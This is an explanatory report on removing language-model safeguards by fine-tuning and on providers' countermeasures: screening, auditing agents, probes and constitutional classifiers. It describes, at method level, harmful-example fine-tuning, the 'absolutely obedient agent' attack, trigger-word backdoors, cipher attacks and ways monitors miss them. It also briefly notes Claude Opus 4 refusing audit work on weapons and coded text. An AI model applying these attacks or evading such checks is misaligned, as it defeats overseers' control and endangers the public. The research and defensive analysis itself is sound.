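# Hosted Access or Open Weights: Controlling AI Models Whose Safeguards Fine-Tuning Can Remove

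## Release options and why fine-tuning removes safeguards

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The company that develops one can keep it on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, or publish it as a file for anyone to download, as Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have done. Either way, the developer usually trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for working malware, but a short, cheap round of extra training can remove those refusals. People can do this training themselves on a downloaded model, and some hosting companies sell it as a service. The case for hosting therefore depends on what a developer can still do after the refusals have been removed.

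### Weights, safety training and fine-tuning

The downloadable file holds the model's weights. A model is a network of simple processing units, and each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training adjusts these numbers whenever the model makes mistakes. Everything the model has learned is in the weights, so anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model.

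Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they feed the model a very large amount of text over weeks or months. The result, called a base model, contains a lot of information and will continue almost any text, harmful or not. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by showing it examples of good answers, or by having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights to make the preferred ones more likely (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests by treating refusal as the good answer.

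Fine-tuning means further training of a model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to train models to refuse certain requests, and outsiders use it for purposes such as adapting a general model to radiology. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) puts its typical cost at under 1% of that of the original training. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, warned that published weights let malicious users avoid the prohibitive expense of pre-training. Tampering is the general term for any change a user makes to a model's weights or internal workings to alter its behaviour.

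A trained refusal is a weight-level safeguard, a pattern in the model's weights that more training can undo. A system-level safeguard sits outside the weights, such as a filter that blocks a harmful prompt before the model receives it or one that checks the answer before the user sees it. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that wraps several models in an interface with content processing and other tools. These filters work only while the provider runs the model. A person running downloaded weights can leave them out, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes disabling them on open models as trivial.

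### Three ways to release a model

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published with all their code and training data. Three of these options matter most for fine-tuning.

Under hosted use without fine-tuning, customers send text to the provider's servers and get text back. Under hosted fine-tuning, the provider also trains a copy of the model on a customer's data and keeps the resulting weights. In the procedure that OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets out, the customer uploads a file of at least ten example conversations, starts a training job, and receives an identifier for the tuned model, to which they can then send requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. (It need not be open source, since developers often keep the training code and data to themselves.)

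| Developer's power | Hosted use, no fine-tuning | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | Prompts and answers | Training data, the tuned model, prompts and answers | Nothing once the user has a copy |
| Observe | All use of the service | All training jobs and use of the service | Nothing on users' own machines |
| Patch | Model and filters | Filters at once; each tuned copy may need its own fix | New versions only, which users may ignore |
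| Withdraw | Yes | Yes, including customers' tuned copies | No |
| Identify users | Through accounts | Through accounts, linked to training data | At most the first downloaders |

Patching here means changing a model or the safeguards around it after release to fix a discovered weakness. The table shows which powers a developer has, but a developer may not use them, or may use them badly. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that a provider can monitor a hosted service, limit how fast people use it, and block a user at any time, but can monitor a locally run model poorly or not at all. They also note that hosting has drawbacks, because monitoring raises privacy concerns for people who submit sensitive data and the provider can change the underlying model without notice.

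### Shevlane's case for structured access

The argument for keeping these powers is called structured access, a name that comes from Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, wrote it during a debate about publication norms, in which AI researchers asked what information about a risky model they should share. He thought the question was too narrow. A model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool that people can use, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. He compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

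He argued that withholding selected information works badly for a dual-use technology, because no amount of information allows only the beneficial uses. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers considered its output often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate any text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Information is also easy to share and can't be taken back.

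Structured access replaces the handover with a controlled interaction. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, either through software or through procedures such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from getting round the use controls by altering the system or building a copy of it. Shevlane thought both kinds could in principle work on software that runs on the user's own machine, but called that an uphill struggle. They are much easier to apply on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for violations, block the people responsible, change the rules over time, and revoke a capability that turns out to be unsafe. The developer can also offer tiered access, giving verified users more capability or fewer restrictions than the general public. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require verifying who a customer is and sometimes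 why they want a service, are the procedural form of the same idea.

He also anticipated hosted fine-tuning, which OpenAI was then planning to offer for GPT-3. He suggested that customers could modify a model "at arm's length" while the developer vetted each proposed change on safety and ethical grounds. This might give a hosted service some of the advantages of open-source software.

One objection to hosted access is that it concentrates power in the companies that own the servers. Shevlane's first reply was that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, much as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to children. His second was that open release spreads power less than people suppose. It lets each user do as they like with the technology but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it, and those who already have money, data or legal authority may gain the most.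 An employee, for example, cannot simply decide to use an AI surveillance system on their boss. The second reply does not fully answer the objection, because users of a hosted model also have no say until someone builds the outside governance that the first reply assumes. The chapter is an argument about which controls hosting makes possible, and it contains no measurements of how well they work.

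### The 2023 fine-tuning experiment

The modification controls performed badly in an early test. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that had been given safety training. They downloaded Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, but could modify OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only through the company's fine-tuning service. They trained each model five times over on the same ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then gave the models 330 other harmful instructions, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

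The rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for the training. It rose from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama 2, and to 80.0% with a hundred examples. OpenAI screened training data at the time, but the attack did not trigger its moderation.

A second attack used ten harmless conversations, which contained nothing such a screen would flag. They taught the model that it was an "absolutely obedient agent" that opens every reply by agreeing. The harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72.1% for Llama 2. In another variant, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse as usual unless three made-up words followed the request. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests without the words and 63.3% of requests with them.

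Customers could also weaken the refusals without meaning to. After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly, another such dataset, had a somewhat smaller effect. These effects were much weaker than those of the deliberate attacks, but they mean that a provider cannot assume an attacker is responsible for every model with weakened refusals.

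People on both sides of the policy debate cite these results because one model was hosted and the other was downloadable. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, says that a closed model with a fine-tuning service is much closer in risk to an open model than policymakers might think. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further and concludes that restricting open weights is misdirected, because most commercial offerings allow fine-tuning and so have the same weakness. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) accepts that safeguards can be removed from closed models too, but holds that removing them is far cheaper and cannot be reversed when the weights are public.

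The claim about cost is hard to reconcile with a hosted attack that cost less than twenty cents. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* puts the cost for a downloaded model at under $200, though for a version of Llama 2 ten times the size. The claim about irreversibility is right, as the later history of the two models shows. OpenAI's list of retired products, *Deprecations*, gives September 13, 2024 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo used in the experiment, and October 23, 2026 for the last general version and customers' tuned copies. Llama 2 has no shutdown date. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosts third-party copies such as TheBloke's *Llama 2 7B Chat GPTQ*, and Meta cannot withdraw the copies on people's own disks.

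The experiment therefore supports a weaker conclusion about hosting than *The Open-Weight Paradox* draws from it. It showed that refusals trained into the weights are equally fragile wherever the weights are hosted, but not that providers can do nothing about it, and Qi and colleagues said themselves that closed models have more options for mitigation. In Shevlane's terms, OpenAI was offering modification at arm's length, with vetting that caught nothing. Providers have since added checks. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks those that fail too often, and Microsoft also screens the training data. According to OpenAI's schedule, it closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026 and will take no new jobs from existing ones after January 6, 2027, which weakens the premise that most commercial models come with fine-tuning.

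### Why a few training steps are enough

Fine-tuning on ten examples can undo safety training that used thousands or millions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a model's answer.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version of the same model had no safety training, but its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1% when its answers were forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had learned in pre-training that a text that opens with a refusal normally continues as one. Safety training can therefore succeed on the usual tests just by making such openings more likely.

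To see whether it does, they compared the safety-trained and base models token by token on a set of harmful answers. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as the probabilities move further apart. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. So once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would.

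The usual training methods do little to make safeguards extend past the opening of a response. People who write example answers do not write ones that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. In RLHF, raters judge the model's own responses, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, they almost never see a harmful opening to mark down.

The arithmetic of fine-tuning does the rest. Training changes the weights so as to reduce a quantity called the loss, which for one example is

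L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request, yₜ is the t-th token of the example answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the request and the earlier tokens. A token with a low probability adds a lot to the sum and has a large effect on the weights. When the example is a harmful answer, the unlikely tokens are the opening ones, because safety training has made the model likely to start with "I cannot" instead. The first steps of training therefore mainly change the start of the answer, where the model would refuse. In an attack with 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

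These measurements come from small models of 2023 and 2024, and newer models may differ in degree. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, though it takes the point from Qi's earlier work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to remove safeguards. Researchers are working on training methods that resist tampering, but nobody should yet rely on a model's refusals if a determined user can train it.

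### Removing a refusal and adding knowledge

Ten examples contain almost no information about explosives or malware, so the substance of the tuned models' answers came from pre-training. The models also answered many kinds of requests that the fine-tuning had not covered, and Stanford HAI infers that fine-tuning had removed the guardrails and exposed existing behaviour rather than adding new behaviour.

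Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge that pre-training did not supply, so the user gets a model that is willing to answer but may answer wrongly. The 88.8% harmfulness rate is best read as a measure of willingness, because GPT-4 judged whether an answer broke the rules, not whether a criminal could use it. Qi and colleagues reported that their tuned models still performed well on ordinary tasks and could produce high-quality harmful text, but also that they had not weighed how much damage each answer might do.

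Fine-tuning can also add abilities, but only if someone obtains training data that contains what the model lacks. One source is a stronger model. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Some of that gain may come from abilities the smaller model already had, so in practice it is hard to separate exposing an ability from adding one. The distinction still matters for policy, because an attacker gains little by removing a weak model's refusals but could gain a great deal by spending the same twenty cents on a very capable one.

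For this reason, many analysts judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can together add a large amount. Hosting has its own complication, leakage, in which unauthorised people obtain a model's weights, its capability or access to it. Someone who steals a hosted model's weights is in the same position as someone who has downloaded an open model, and distillation can copy part of a model's ability without anyone stealing the weights.

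If anyone who can train a model can remove its refusals, which controls still work, and how much protection do they give beyond what remains once the weights are public?

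## Checking fine-tuning jobs before a model is served

A provider that sells fine-tuning handles the whole job, from the customer's uploaded file to the finished model, and can stop it at any stage. When people train downloaded weights on their own machines, nobody else can stop the job this way. How much safety this control adds depends on how well the provider can tell malicious jobs from ordinary ones. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI auditor that flagged malicious jobs a little over half the time. If malicious customers are rare, though, most alarms from such an auditor will be false.

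### From upload to serving

To start a fine-tuning job, a customer supplies a file of example conversations and picks the model to train, which can be one of OpenAI's own or one the customer has already tuned. OpenAI recommends starting with about 50 good examples.

The provider then screens the file. Microsoft does this automatically while importing the data, and the job fails if the screen finds content above a set level of severity. The customer gets a message naming the types of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and is not charged. Such a screen can stop someone who uploads openly harmful text, although OpenAI's version failed to catch text like this in the 2023 experiment.

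Screening the training data works much less well when the harm lies in what the examples teach together. Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that rates text for harm, on the eight attack datasets in their study, and it flagged nothing in most of them. It raised the most flags in two datasets they had built on HelpSteer, an ordinary question-and-answer dataset from Nvidia. The tool flags 10.75% of HelpSteer itself, including a harmless musing on death. One of the two datasets contained a small share of planted attack examples, and the tool flagged none of them. A stricter setting would therefore probably reject a lot of ordinary data before it stopped these attacks.

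Checks on individual training examples or requests cannot catch every harmful fine-tuning job, as Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed for the UK AI Security Institute in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*. Better classifiers won't fully solve this, so a provider has to look at the job as a whole.

The provider also runs the training and can change it. Egler and colleagues mention three methods that other researchers have tried: adding safety examples to the customer's data, removing examples that look risky, and suppressing activity inside the model that is linked to unwanted behaviour. None of these requires a judgement about the customer's intentions, so they can also help honest customers whose data would have accidentally weakened the model's refusals. It is difficult to do this without spoiling the change the customer is paying for.

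Once training ends, the provider tests the model. OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, ranging from hate and self-harm to instructions for illegal acts, each with a preset pass mark. If the model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which category it failed so that the customer can correct the data and train again. Honest customers need this information, but it is also useful to dishonest ones. Microsoft also tests each tuned model before the customer can deploy it.

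A standard test shows how the model answers questions in the provider's own wording. It can miss a model that misbehaves only under some condition, like the one Qi and colleagues trained to misbehave in response to three made-up words. Egler and colleagues saw this in many of their attack models, which looked fairly safe on a standard set of harmful questions but gave harmful answers when the researchers put the questions in the form the models had been trained to answer.

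Approval in OpenAI's procedure depends on the pass marks, so a model that passes can go into service without anyone at the company having read the training data. After that, the provider has to rely on filters that monitor the model in use.

### An auditor that examines the whole job

The usual checks cover the data and the tuned model separately. A human investigator would read the data, form a suspicion, and then test the model for that particular problem. Egler and colleagues gave this work to an auditing agent, a language model that can use software tools and choose its next step based on what it has found so far.

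Their auditor was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with written instructions but no special training. They did not use the larger Claude Opus 4 because its own safeguards made it refuse to deal with weapons questions or coded text. The auditor had the customer's dataset, the original model and the tuned model, and up to six tools. It could:

- read single examples from the dataset;
- get a summary of the whole dataset, which another model prepared in chunks of 100 examples;
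- put the same question to both models and compare the answers;
- run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, the same set that Qi and colleagues used;
- run that test in a tailored form, with the requests changed to match a pattern in the training data;
- write and run short programs.

It ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10 and the reasons for that score. A simple audit, with access only to the dataset and the two models, took about 24 steps and several minutes, and cost about $1.

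The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service to produce 13 models. Eight were malicious, and all eight had got past OpenAI's existing defences. Two of these stop refusing when a request comes with a particular instruction, including the "absolutely obedient agent" from 2023. Another two answer harmful requests in a code they learned in training. For a fifth model, 1% of the training examples came from an attack and the rest were ordinary.

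The remaining three depend on less obvious effects of training. One model was trained on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Another was trained to behave the same way, but only when a trigger phrase is present, which makes it a backdoor. The last was trained on sequences of numbers written by a misbehaving model. Such sequences can pass on some of the misbehaviour, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

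The five benign models were meant to be hard to recognize as benign. Their training data were Alpaca, HelpSteer, a set of questions about proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching, which does not cause the wider bad effect.

The researchers ran 20 audits of every model with each set of tools, for a total of more than 1,400. They then chose a cut-off score and counted every audit at or above it as an alarm. The detection rate is the share of audits of malicious models that counted as alarms, and the false-positive rate is the same share for benign models. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates.

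| What the auditor could use | Detection with no false positives | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to the two models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
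| The same, plus summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus summaries and programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With every tool available, the auditor reached its best detection rate, 56.2% (90 of 160 audits) at a 1% false-positive rate. The standard test alone, which is closest to a provider's usual check, reached 19.4%. Reading the data was the most useful single tool because the auditor could learn from it what to test for. Using the summaries, the auditor found attack examples that made up only 1% of a dataset, and it learned to read and write both codes from the examples alone.

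The 56.2% figure is uncertain because there were only 100 audits of benign models for each set of tools. A 1% false-positive rate therefore means a single false alarm, and one or two unlucky audits can shift the cut-off. This is probably why detection was only 4.2% when the auditor had everything except the ability to run programs. At a 5% false-positive rate, that set-up was almost level with the one that reached 56.2%. Egler and colleagues also report a measure that covers every possible cut-off, the chance that a malicious model's audit scores higher than a benign one's. By this measure, more tools did not always make the auditor better. It was 0.811 with all the tools, 0.849 with the training data alone, and highest, at 0.865, with the tailored test together with the data and questions.

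Repeating the audit improved detection more dependably. In a second set-up, ten auditors examined the same model separately. A lead auditor then read their conclusions, could look through their full records, and made further checks. Using only the data and questions, this set-up detected 49.4% with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools. Pooling the audits helped because single audits varied a lot and some fixated on one odd example.

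The auditor flagged every attack in at least some audits. The number sequences were the hardest to catch. The backdoored model received some of the highest scores, but the researchers suspect that Claude's training data included discussions of such "sleeper agents". If so, the results may overstate how well the auditor would detect an attack that nobody has written about yet. The researchers tried to distract the auditor and failed, though they expect that a skilled attacker might succeed. They say the detector needs more work before a provider could deploy it.

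Some of the false alarms were partly justified. The Kashmiri model did sometimes answer harmful requests, though not very usefully. The protein model, by contrast, got high scores because the auditor mistook its training data for false medical information. The researchers also point out that a strong enough auditor can prompt even a benign model into misbehaving. The jobs are labeled by the customer's intent, but the auditor can only measure the model's behavior, and ordinary training can weaken refusals too. If some honest jobs produce unsafe models, no auditor can fully separate honest jobs from malicious ones.

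Cost is a smaller obstacle. The fine-tuning jobs in the study cost $120 on average, so a $1 audit added less than 1%. For very small jobs, the audit could cost more than the training, as it would have for the 2023 attack, which cost less than twenty cents to train. A current model would probably make a better auditor than Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025, since Egler and colleagues note that models had only recently become able to learn a code from examples.

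### Probes of the model's internal activity

The auditor could only question the models from outside. A provider also holds the weights, so it can record the activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes a prompt. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) used activations to detect harmful requests written in cipher. It also introduced the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) for comparing such defences.

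Their detector is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer of the network. If h(x) stands for the activations at that layer when the model reaches the last token of prompt x, the probe p gives

0 ≤ p(h(x)) ≤ 1

where a higher value means that the prompt is more likely to be harmful. The provider can reject prompts above one cut-off and send those in a middle band for review. The probe adds very little computing cost, because the model has to produce the activations anyway.

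Youstra and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, to stand in for a hosted one. They tuned separate copies for ordinary purposes, such as general chat and protein science, and for answering harmful requests in seven codes. They trained one probe on activations from several of these copies. They tested it on new prompts, and kept some ordinary tasks and three of the codes out of its training entirely.

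The probe correctly classified 100% of the harmful prompts in the four codes it was trained on. It scored 96.8% and 99.3% on two new codes of a familiar type, and 99.5% on a code of an unfamiliar type. The headline figure of over 99% therefore holds for six of the seven codes. On the ordinary fine-tunes, accuracy was at least 99.6%.

Other monitors did worse on the hardest codes. OpenAI's moderation tool caught almost nothing in any of the seven codes. A Claude model from October 2024, told to look for coded messages, caught everything in five of them but only 80.7% and 45.8% in the other two. The tuned model, asked to judge its own input, scored between 87% and 89% on those two. A provider could hardly rely on that method, because the attacker has trained the model doing the judging.

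The probe generalises across codes better than one might expect, but it is unclear whether it generalises to other attacks, because the benchmark contains only code-based ones. The researchers did not train it on the type of attack that Davies and colleagues studied, or test it against attackers who know about it and adapt. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new codes, and adding even one family of codes to its training helped a great deal, so a provider needs some examples of the kind of attack it hopes to catch.

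The probe may also be detecting coded text rather than harmful content. For the models trained on codes, the benchmark includes harmful coded prompts but no harmless ones, so a probe that only recognised coded text would score well. Another experiment counts against this explanation, though it covered only a handful of examples. When the researchers pushed the model's activity along the directions that the probe uses, the model's answer to a sample harmful question changed and its answer to a harmless one did not. Customers with a legitimate reason to use an unusual notation would want better evidence before a provider switched on such a probe.

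The 99% also can't be compared with Egler and colleagues' 56.2%. The probe checks single prompts for a narrow class of attack once the model is in service, while the auditor checks whole fine-tuning jobs for eight kinds of attack before anyone can use the resulting model. The two could work together, and Egler and colleagues list probes among the tools they would like to add to the auditor.

### What the error rates mean for reviewers

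The value of an alarm depends on how common malicious jobs are. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives 50,000 jobs in a year and 50 of them are malicious. It audits every job with a detection rate of 56.2% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Illustrative year | Malicious jobs | Ordinary jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 28 | 500 | 528 |
| No alarm | 22 | 49,450 | 49,472 |
| Total | 50 | 49,950 | 50,000 |

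Only about 5% of the alarms are real. In general, if m is the share of jobs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = dm / (dm + f(1 − m))

Here m is 0.001, so the small error rate f applies to almost a thousand times as many jobs as d does. An alarm still raises the chance that a job is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19, but that isn't enough to conclude that anyone is guilty.

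A provider that blocked every flagged job automatically would therefore turn away about 500 honest customers to stop 28 attacks. Judging by the false alarms in the study, those customers would tend to be people working on computer security, on medicine, or in languages that the original model handles badly. It seems much better to hold flagged jobs for a person to review. At an hour each, 528 reviews would take one person about 13 weeks, which a large company can easily staff. Keeping reviewers alert would be harder, because someone who has cleared 18 false alarms in a row may well clear the nineteenth job even if it is an attack.

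Review doesn't cover the 22 malicious jobs that raised no alarm. The resulting models are served, and only later monitoring can find them. That count is also based on one attempt per attacker. If an attacker could submit three separate jobs, each with an independent 56.2% chance of detection, the chance that at least one would get through is 1 − 0.562³, or 82%. So the provider has to respond to an alarm by acting against the customer as well as the job, which requires knowing who the customer is.

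Fewer false alarms would help reviewers more than better detection would. If the auditor caught all 50 malicious jobs but still had a 1% false-positive rate, only 9% of alarms would be real. If it still caught 28 but had a 0.1% false-positive rate, 36% would be real. One way to reduce false alarms is to use the ten-auditor version on flagged jobs only. At about $1 per simple audit, this would cost a little over $5,000 for the 528 flagged jobs, plus the cost of the lead auditors, compared with more than $500,000 for all 50,000 jobs. It would remove false alarms caused by one auditor's odd judgement, but probably not those caused by unusual data, which all ten auditors would see.

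All these inputs are uncertain, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't establish its size. With 500 malicious jobs instead of 50, about 36% of alarms would be real, and with five, fewer than 1%. One false alarm in 100 audits would be statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of around 5% even if the audits had been independent, and these were repeated audits of just five models. At 5%, the provider would have some 2,500 false alarms a year, and about 1% of its alarms would be real.

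### Who still offers hosted fine-tuning

These checks matter only where companies still sell fine-tuning, and OpenAI is closing its service in stages. It stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it shut out organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It plans to end all new jobs on January 6, 2027.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models", that writing better prompts is now cheaper and faster, and that it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. None of these reasons concerns misuse, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI had lost confidence in its checks.

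Few models are left to fine-tune in the meantime. OpenAI's guide lists three for ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a second method, in which the customer supplies a program that grades the model's answers, but it worked only with o4-mini. The company's schedule set October 23, 2026 as the retirement date for both o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini follow on January 14, 2027, along with all customers' tuned copies. A model trained on the last permitted day will therefore normally be in service for about a week, although OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

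Other companies have continued to sell fine-tuning. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the main developers in late 2025, Google offered fine-tuning for five models through its Vertex AI cloud service: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Flash-Lite and Pro. Anthropic offered it only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's Bedrock service. Sawers reported that both services were still available in May 2026, and Microsoft was also offering hosted fine-tuning in its Foundry service that month. The models on offer may have changed since, because these companies retire models quickly.

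Except for Google, the developers in that comparison did not let customers fine-tune their strongest closed models. OpenAI's flagship at the time was GPT-5, and Anthropic's was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Withholding the strongest models limits the damage from a harmful job that the checks miss, and it causes no false alarms.

Some customers who lose access to a hosted service will turn to open-weight models. Sawers notes that the cheaper methods of fine-tuning remain fully available on these models. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta, DeepSeek and the Chinese company Z.ai had each published the full weights of a leading model without safeguards designed to resist tampering.

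## Monitoring a fine-tuned model in use

A provider that has missed a malicious fine-tuning job can still monitor how the customer uses the tuned model, which it could not do if the customer were running downloaded weights. Classifiers score each exchange as it happens, and other automated systems track each account over time and compare it with others. Staff investigate the worst cases and may suspend the customer.

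### Filters that the customer cannot train

The classifier that filters prompts and answers is normally a separate model, so fine-tuning changes the weights of a copy of the main model but leaves the classifier as it was. Even if a customer trains away every refusal, each prompt and answer still has to pass the classifier. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* calls this trusted monitoring, as opposed to asking the tuned model to judge its own input.

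Anthropic has published detailed measurements of its filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained the filters from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote sample requests and answers for each rule. The researchers then made more samples by translating these, rewording them and combining them with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. To cover a new danger, a developer can add rules and retrain the filters without changing the main model.

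The system has two classifiers. One scores the prompt. The other scores the answer again after every token, estimating

p(harmful | t₁, …, tₖ)

which is the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, given its first k tokens. When the estimate passes a set threshold, the service cuts the answer off.

### Measured performance

Anthropic first let people attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a successful attack. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers were mainly worried about a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most questions in a field, because a novice needs reliable help with every step of a long process.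 None of the 113 reports described an attack that got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show why partial success may not be enough for an attacker. Their best attacker got detailed answers to 60% of the questions. If the steps of a process are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This estimate probably overstates the filter's protection, since incomplete answers can also help and an attacker can look elsewhere for the missing steps.

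The prototype was too strict for real use and refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website. In tests, a revised version aimed at chemical weapons blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts unlike those in its training data, while the model's own refusals blocked 14%. The revised version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 real conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic later reported that one participant in a bug bounty had found a universal jailbreak.

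Further testing showed that scoring prompts and answers separately can miss harmful answers that look harmless without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This required 50% more computation. To reduce that, they built a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe on the main model's activations.

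Testers tried to make each system answer eight weapons-related questions. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got the system to answer more than five of them in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gave.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused | Added computing, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
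| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in computing is large and hard to dispute. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the first system's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments between rounds. Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

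The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but that comparison is weaker because the original figure came from a different set of rules and a small sample. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade each refused slightly less than the final system.

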